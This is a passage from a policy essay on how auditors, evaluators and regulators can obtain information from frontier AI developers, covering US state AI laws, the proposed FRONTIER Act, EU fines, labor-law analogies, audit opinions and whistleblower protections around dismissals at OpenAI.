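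OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law that requires audits. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that the trade group Chamber of Progress called the audit requirement "all liability and no standards". The same complaint would apply to the FRONTIER Act, which calls for auditors to follow generally accepted approaches when few exist for frontier AI.

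The bill would partly address this by obliging the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, and by giving licensed verifiers immunity from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Immunity might persuade more organizations to become verifiers, but it would also remove one reason to verify carefully. The government would have to make up for that by revoking the licenses of verifiers that do poor work.

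This would put a lot of trust in the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would license verifiers and settle disputes about redactions. Concerns about political pressure on CAISSI therefore apply here too. State attorneys general would be a useful check, because those who opted in could receive reports and go to court. But they couldn't bring a case against a developer over violations the US attorney general was already pursuing against it.

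On balance, the bill would improve outside oversight if Congress kept the access rights and fixed the timing gap. It would worsen oversight if Congress kept the limits on state laws but weakened the audits, because Illinois would lose the only audit requirement that a legislature has enacted.

### Who has an enforceable claim

In the table, a claim counts as enforceable if someone can go to court over a refusal, even if the overseer who needs the information cannot.

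| Law or arrangement | Overseer | What the overseer can insist on | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | California attorney general |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and anything its rules validly add | The department and, for some duties, the New York attorney general |
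| Illinois act, from January 2027 | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Incident reports and, for the agency, summaries of internal risks | Illinois attorney general |
| Illinois act, from January 2028 | Auditor hired by the developer | Access for the annual audit | Illinois attorney general |
| White House accord | Outside assessors | Nothing | Nobody |
| Voluntary testing agreements | CAISSI | Only what a binding agreement promises | The government, if the terms are binding |
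| General investigative powers | FTC, attorneys general and congressional committees | Records relevant to an inquiry within their authority | The investigating body, through the courts |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Hired auditors and licensed verifiers | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Incident reports, and verifiers' full reports and supporting material | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
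| Any of these | University researcher without an official role or contract | Nothing beyond what developers must publish | Nobody, for unpublished information |

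## Refusals, delays and false answers

California's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report an incident, but winning the case a year later wouldn't help officials respond to that incident. The value of a right to information depends on what happens when a developer violates it, and how soon. American labor law provides a long record of enforcing such rights, much of it discouraging.

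### What an employer risks by delaying

An employer has to answer a union's request for information promptly, and USW tells its stewards that unreasonable delay is as serious a violation as refusal. USW's guide suggests one or two weeks for simple records, such as attendance sheets. The Labor Board considers how complex and extensive the information is and how hard it is to retrieve, rather than setting a fixed deadline.

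A union asked the Permanente Medical Group for data to help it judge a joint committee's coming recommendations. The company supplied some of the data three months later, within days of the committee's final report, because it thought they were not relevant until then. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Permanente Medical Group, Inc* (2024), a nonprecedential decision, the Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning because the union was entitled to the data when it asked. By analogy, a developer couldn't withhold test results from an auditor until the day it released the model.

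A good excuse covers only the part of a delay that it explains. One employer had suffered a ransomware attack about a month before the union's request. An NLRB judge accepted that the attack explained some of the fifteen-week delay, but not all of it, and criticized the employer for not keeping the union informed. In a simpler case about one worker's discipline, the NLRB found that staff vacations explained only some of the delay, and cited an earlier ruling against a wait of about seven weeks.

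An employer that unlawfully withholds information from a union faces mild consequences. The United Steelworkers (USW) says the usual remedy is an order to supply the information and post a notice. The National Labor Relations Board can't fine the employer, and if the employer ignores the order, the Board has to ask a federal appeals court to enforce it. An employer that expects to lose may therefore gain by waiting.

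### How long the cases take

In the 2025 fiscal year, the NLRB's field offices took an average of 258 days to reach a determination on a charge, against a goal of about 100. This average covers every kind of unfair labor practice, and clearing old cases may have raised it. A determination is only the first stage. The Board could not decide cases for nearly three-quarters of that year because it had too few members for a quorum. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, complained that a party who lost before a judge could appeal to a Board that was unable to rule. The Board regained its quorum in December 2025, according to McNees' *NLRB 2025 Year End Review*.

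Employers complain about the delays too. LRI Consulting Services' *What Caused The NLRB's Inherited Backlog And A Tripling Of ULP Cases* puts the median age of settled charges at 657 days, up from 279 before 2021, and argues that small companies suffer from the uncertainty. The GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, had earlier found that about 10% of the cases appealed to the Board between 1984 and 1989 took from three to more than seven years to decide.

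By the time an order arrives, the union may no longer need the information. The parties in *Truitt* had settled before the Supreme Court ruled. In another case, the worker had already won his grievance when the NLRB issued its decision. One Board member thought the outstanding request for documents was moot, but the majority disagreed.

Delays on this scale would do even more damage in AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a 258-day investigation could outlast two releases. It also rates model audits as going out of date faster than governance audits. A safety committee's minutes might still be useful if they were ordered late. Test results ordered after a release could show that the developer had hidden something, but they couldn't influence the decision to release.

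### Fines

Suppose a model broke into a practice network on three of ten internal attempts, and an overseer asks to see the results before the model is released. The developer could answer late, by sending all ten results after the release. It could answer partly, by sending only the seven failures. Or it could answer falsely, by sending ten failures from an older model and saying they came from the new one.

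The European Commission could fine a developer for any of these answers, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* covers failure to comply with a request, as well as incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is

maximum fine = the larger of 3% of annual worldwide turnover and €15 million

Once a developer's turnover exceeds €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a developer for refusing a request without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

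The Commission called its first requests, in August, "simple". Under EU competition law, a company can't be fined for leaving a simple request unanswered, though it can be fined for giving a misleading answer. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such exception for simple requests, but a developer might still argue that it can't be fined for ignoring one.

Fines are a slow remedy for delay, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. In competition cases, the Commission can also impose a daily penalty until the company answers. The AI Act doesn't clearly give the Commission this power over AI developers, but it should.

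A false answer can also go undetected for years. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link them. The Commission found that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million but let the merger stand.

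A developer that cared only about money would compare the gain from lying with

expected fine = probability of detection × size of the fine

If the chance of detection is 5%, a €600 million fine has an expected cost of €30 million, which may be less than the cost of postponing a release. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would deter far more than any plausible increase in the maximum fine.

American state penalties are much smaller. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. These laws penalize companies for failing to file reports or making false statements, but generally not for failing to answer a follow-up question.

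Even a large fine depends on somebody proving that the answer was false. In February, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that certain safeguards weren't required because proxy tests and internal experts had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. An outsider would need the test results and the experts' reasoning to judge whether that reply was fair.

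### Treating a refusal as evidence

An overseer can also draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that a missing fact is unfavorable to whoever withheld it. Under American trade law, for example, if a foreign company doesn't do its best to answer the Commerce Department's questions about its prices, the department can fill the gap with facts that count against the company.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often a developer with nothing to hide would also refuse. By Bayes' rule,

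P(bad | refusal) = P(refusal | bad) × P(bad) / [P(refusal | bad) × P(bad) + P(refusal | good) × P(good)]

Suppose the overseer initially puts the chance that the hacking results are bad at 20%, and that a developer with bad results would refuse to share them 90% of the time. If a developer with good results would refuse 30% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of bad results to 43%. If a developer with good results would also refuse 90% of the time, perhaps because it never shares anything, the chance stays at 20%. But if the threat of a fine cuts that developer's refusal rate to 5%, a refusal raises the chance to 82%. A refusal is therefore much stronger evidence of bad results when the overseer is entitled to the information than when it has asked for a favor.

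Presuming the worst until the developer answers works well against delay. If a regulator presumes that a model can hack until the developer hands over the test results, the developer has a reason to hurry. The presumption works against a partial answer only if the overseer knows that something is missing, for example because it has a list of the tests. It does nothing about a false answer that looks complete.

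An evaluator can draw the inference on its own and explain it in a report. A regulator would need legal authority to restrict a model on that basis. In the EU, it would also have difficulty imposing a fine, because an accused company is presumed innocent. An overseer should not infer much from a justified refusal, because a developer that won't send a weapon recipe to an auditor without secure facilities would refuse whatever the rest of its records showed.

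### Less assurance, or no opinion

Financial auditors have standard responses to missing evidence. If the gap might affect only one part of the accounts, they give a qualified opinion, which approves the rest. If it might undermine the accounts as a whole, they disclaim an opinion, meaning that they reach no conclusion. An adverse opinion, by contrast, means that they have found the accounts to be seriously wrong.

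An AI auditor still waiting for results from hacking tests could issue a qualified opinion saying that the developer's monitoring was sound but that the auditor had reached no conclusion about hacking. If the developer withheld most of its test results, the auditor should disclaim an opinion on the model's safety. If the auditor later discovered that some results came from an older model, it should withdraw any opinion that relied on them.

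Accountants also offer limited assurance, for which they do less work and report only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a problem. This wording could easily mislead the public about AI. An auditor who had received only the seven failures could truthfully write, "We found no evidence that the model can hack." The report should also state what the auditor requested and didn't get.

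An evaluator can lower its assurance without a statute, provided its contract lets it publish the conclusion. But a disclaimer of opinion does less harm to an AI developer than to a listed company, because the developer can usually release its model anyway, while American securities regulators generally won't accept accounts on which the auditor has disclaimed an opinion. A legislature could change this by making a favorable opinion a condition of release, but it would first need standards for what the auditor must check.

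### Publishing the request

Overseers can also publish what they asked for, when they asked, and what the developer sent or refused, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI. If naming a document would reveal a secret, a general description such as "results of a hacking test" is usually enough. An academic can publish a refused request without anyone's permission, but an evaluator under contract must first check that the contract's secrecy terms allow it. Officials may need a statute that exempts such notices from their duty of secrecy.

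The tools would have the following effects on the three kinds of answer:

| Tool | Late answer | Partial answer | Misleading answer | Does it need a statute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to produce | Often comes too late | Fills a known gap | Helps only after someone suspects the answer | Yes, or a contract that a court can enforce |
| Fine | Punishes it afterwards | Punishes a gap that someone finds | Punishes a lie that someone proves | Yes |
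| Adverse inference | Gives a reason to hurry | Works on a known gap | No effect until exposed | Only for legal consequences |
| Less assurance or no opinion | Leaves the question open | Narrows the conclusion | The opinion may be wrong | No |
| Public notice | Shows the delay | Shows a known gap | Records the lie as an answer | No, unless secrecy rules forbid it |

An evaluator acting alone should probably respond to refusals and delays by publishing a list of its requests and giving a lower level of assurance. Readers can then see which conclusions to doubt, and the evaluator doesn't have to prove that the developer acted in bad faith. But a false answer has to be discovered first, and the people best placed to discover it work for the developer.

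### The dismissals at OpenAI

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on October 29. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its August 31 reply to an earlier letter about its security. If the reports are right, OpenAI left out something important, and Congress could hardly have noticed the omission without help from insiders.

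The October letter was mainly about three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired at the start of that month. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's contact for the outside investigators of the breach, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe.

OpenAI accused the three researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". It said they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). According to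 Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. The company suspected a leak of model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

The researchers denied sharing confidential information with outsiders. In an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answered several of the accusations:

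- Korbak said he had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. He told the public separately that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models possible to monitor. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed.
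- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the company to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message she reported it within minutes.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, and disappearing messages make it harder to check what somebody shared. But disappearing messages are common on Signal and don't prove a leak. The researchers have given a much more specific account than OpenAI, although they have an obvious interest in how the dispute looks.

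The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up, even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. An engineer who knows that an evaluator has received the wrong test results may now hesitate to say so, particularly if nobody can explain what staff are allowed to say. The researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff can work with outside safety groups. In a memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with their recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. Written rules on working with outside groups would be better evidence of this than the memo.

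### What whistleblower rules protect

Under California's SB 53, large developers may not stop employees from disclosing violations of the act or activities that pose a catastrophic risk. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employees need only reasonable cause to believe there is such a violation or risk. They can go to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or authorized investigators. The act limits those investigators to colleagues with authority to look into the problem, and it protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

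All three researchers probably had jobs of that kind, but METR and Greenblatt aren't on the list of recipients, so the act would not have protected a warning to them. The act is also poorly suited to ordinary cooperation with an evaluator, such as explaining a test log without alleging wrongdoing. And it doesn't excuse a real breach of an unrelated rule, such as reading someone else's email.

The act would be more useful to an employee who had first complained to a manager or the attorney general. Once the employee shows that the complaint contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. A developer could not do that by referring vaguely to trust.

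Another California law protects people who report suspected violations of the law inside their company. Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI dismissed in September 2025, sued the company in June 2026. He was dismissed days before he planned to present safety findings to the company's leaders, according to Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. His case shows the limits of such laws, because he filed the suit nine months after his dismissal.

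Many dangerous practices are still legal, so laws that protect only reports of illegal conduct don't cover people who report them. LawAI, a legal research institute, says this concern led to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley. OpenAI has had its own policy against retaliation since 2024, according to AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. But a company judges complaints under its own policy and can change that policy.

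In Europe, the AI Office has an online tool through which people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and then exchange messages with officials. An employee could use it to tell the Commission that a developer's answer was false, and the Commission could then demand the underlying records. If only a few people knew the answer was false, though, the employer may be able to work out who reported it. EU law forbids retaliation against people who report such breaches, but an engineer fired in San Francisco probably couldn't use that law to get the job back. The tool doesn't cover conversations with a private evaluator.

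Legislators could fix part of this by adding statutory auditors and contracted evaluators to the people employees can safely tell. These auditors and evaluators already have a duty of secrecy, so the change would expose few trade secrets. The change should also protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions truthfully, whether or not they suspect a violation.

### Whether evaluators can afford to report a refusal

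Most of the tools that need no statute work only if evaluators are willing to use them, and an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has reasons not to. It can't do its work without access, and if it reports a refusal, the developer is more likely to end that access or offer less next time. Keeping quiet carries little risk, because readers don't know what the evaluator asked for. The evaluator can also justify its silence by reasoning that keeping its access does more good than one complaint.

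The investigators of the Hugging Face breach admitted to a concern of this kind. Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, perhaps for unrelated reasons. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the worst of what Balesni feared did not happen.

An evaluator also needs readers to trust it, so "cannot afford" is too strong. Transluce publicly described the limits of its access before its work at OpenAI had begun. Still, disclosing terms that the developer has already accepted is easier than reporting an unexpected refusal halfway through. A contract could make refusals easier to report by requiring the evaluator to publish every request and response, since a routine list looks less like an accusation.

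Independent funding is the most common reply, but it solves only part of the problem. METR takes no money from the leading developers, but it still needs their records. Independent funding lets an evaluator keep operating after a developer denies it access, but doesn't restore that access.

Having several evaluators puts more pressure on a developer to disclose information. If one reports that it received the training records and another reports a refusal, the developer has to explain the difference, and excluding every critic would look bad. But a developer can also give the most work to whichever evaluator complains least, so evaluators who hope to be invited back may all keep quiet about refusals.

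If a public body appointed the evaluators, developers could no longer reward evaluators for keeping quiet about problems. An experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, run by Esther Duflo and three other economists, provides good evidence for this. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so these results can't be attributed to random appointment alone, and measuring pollution is much simpler than assessing an AI model.

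Public appointment needs a statute, and the appointing body may be short of experts or under political pressure. The European Commission can already appoint experts for its own evaluations. In Illinois, where the developer chooses its annual auditor, the legislature could still require the developer to pay but have a state agency assign the auditor for a fixed term of several years. The auditor could then report a missing file in the first year without worrying that the developer would replace it in the second.
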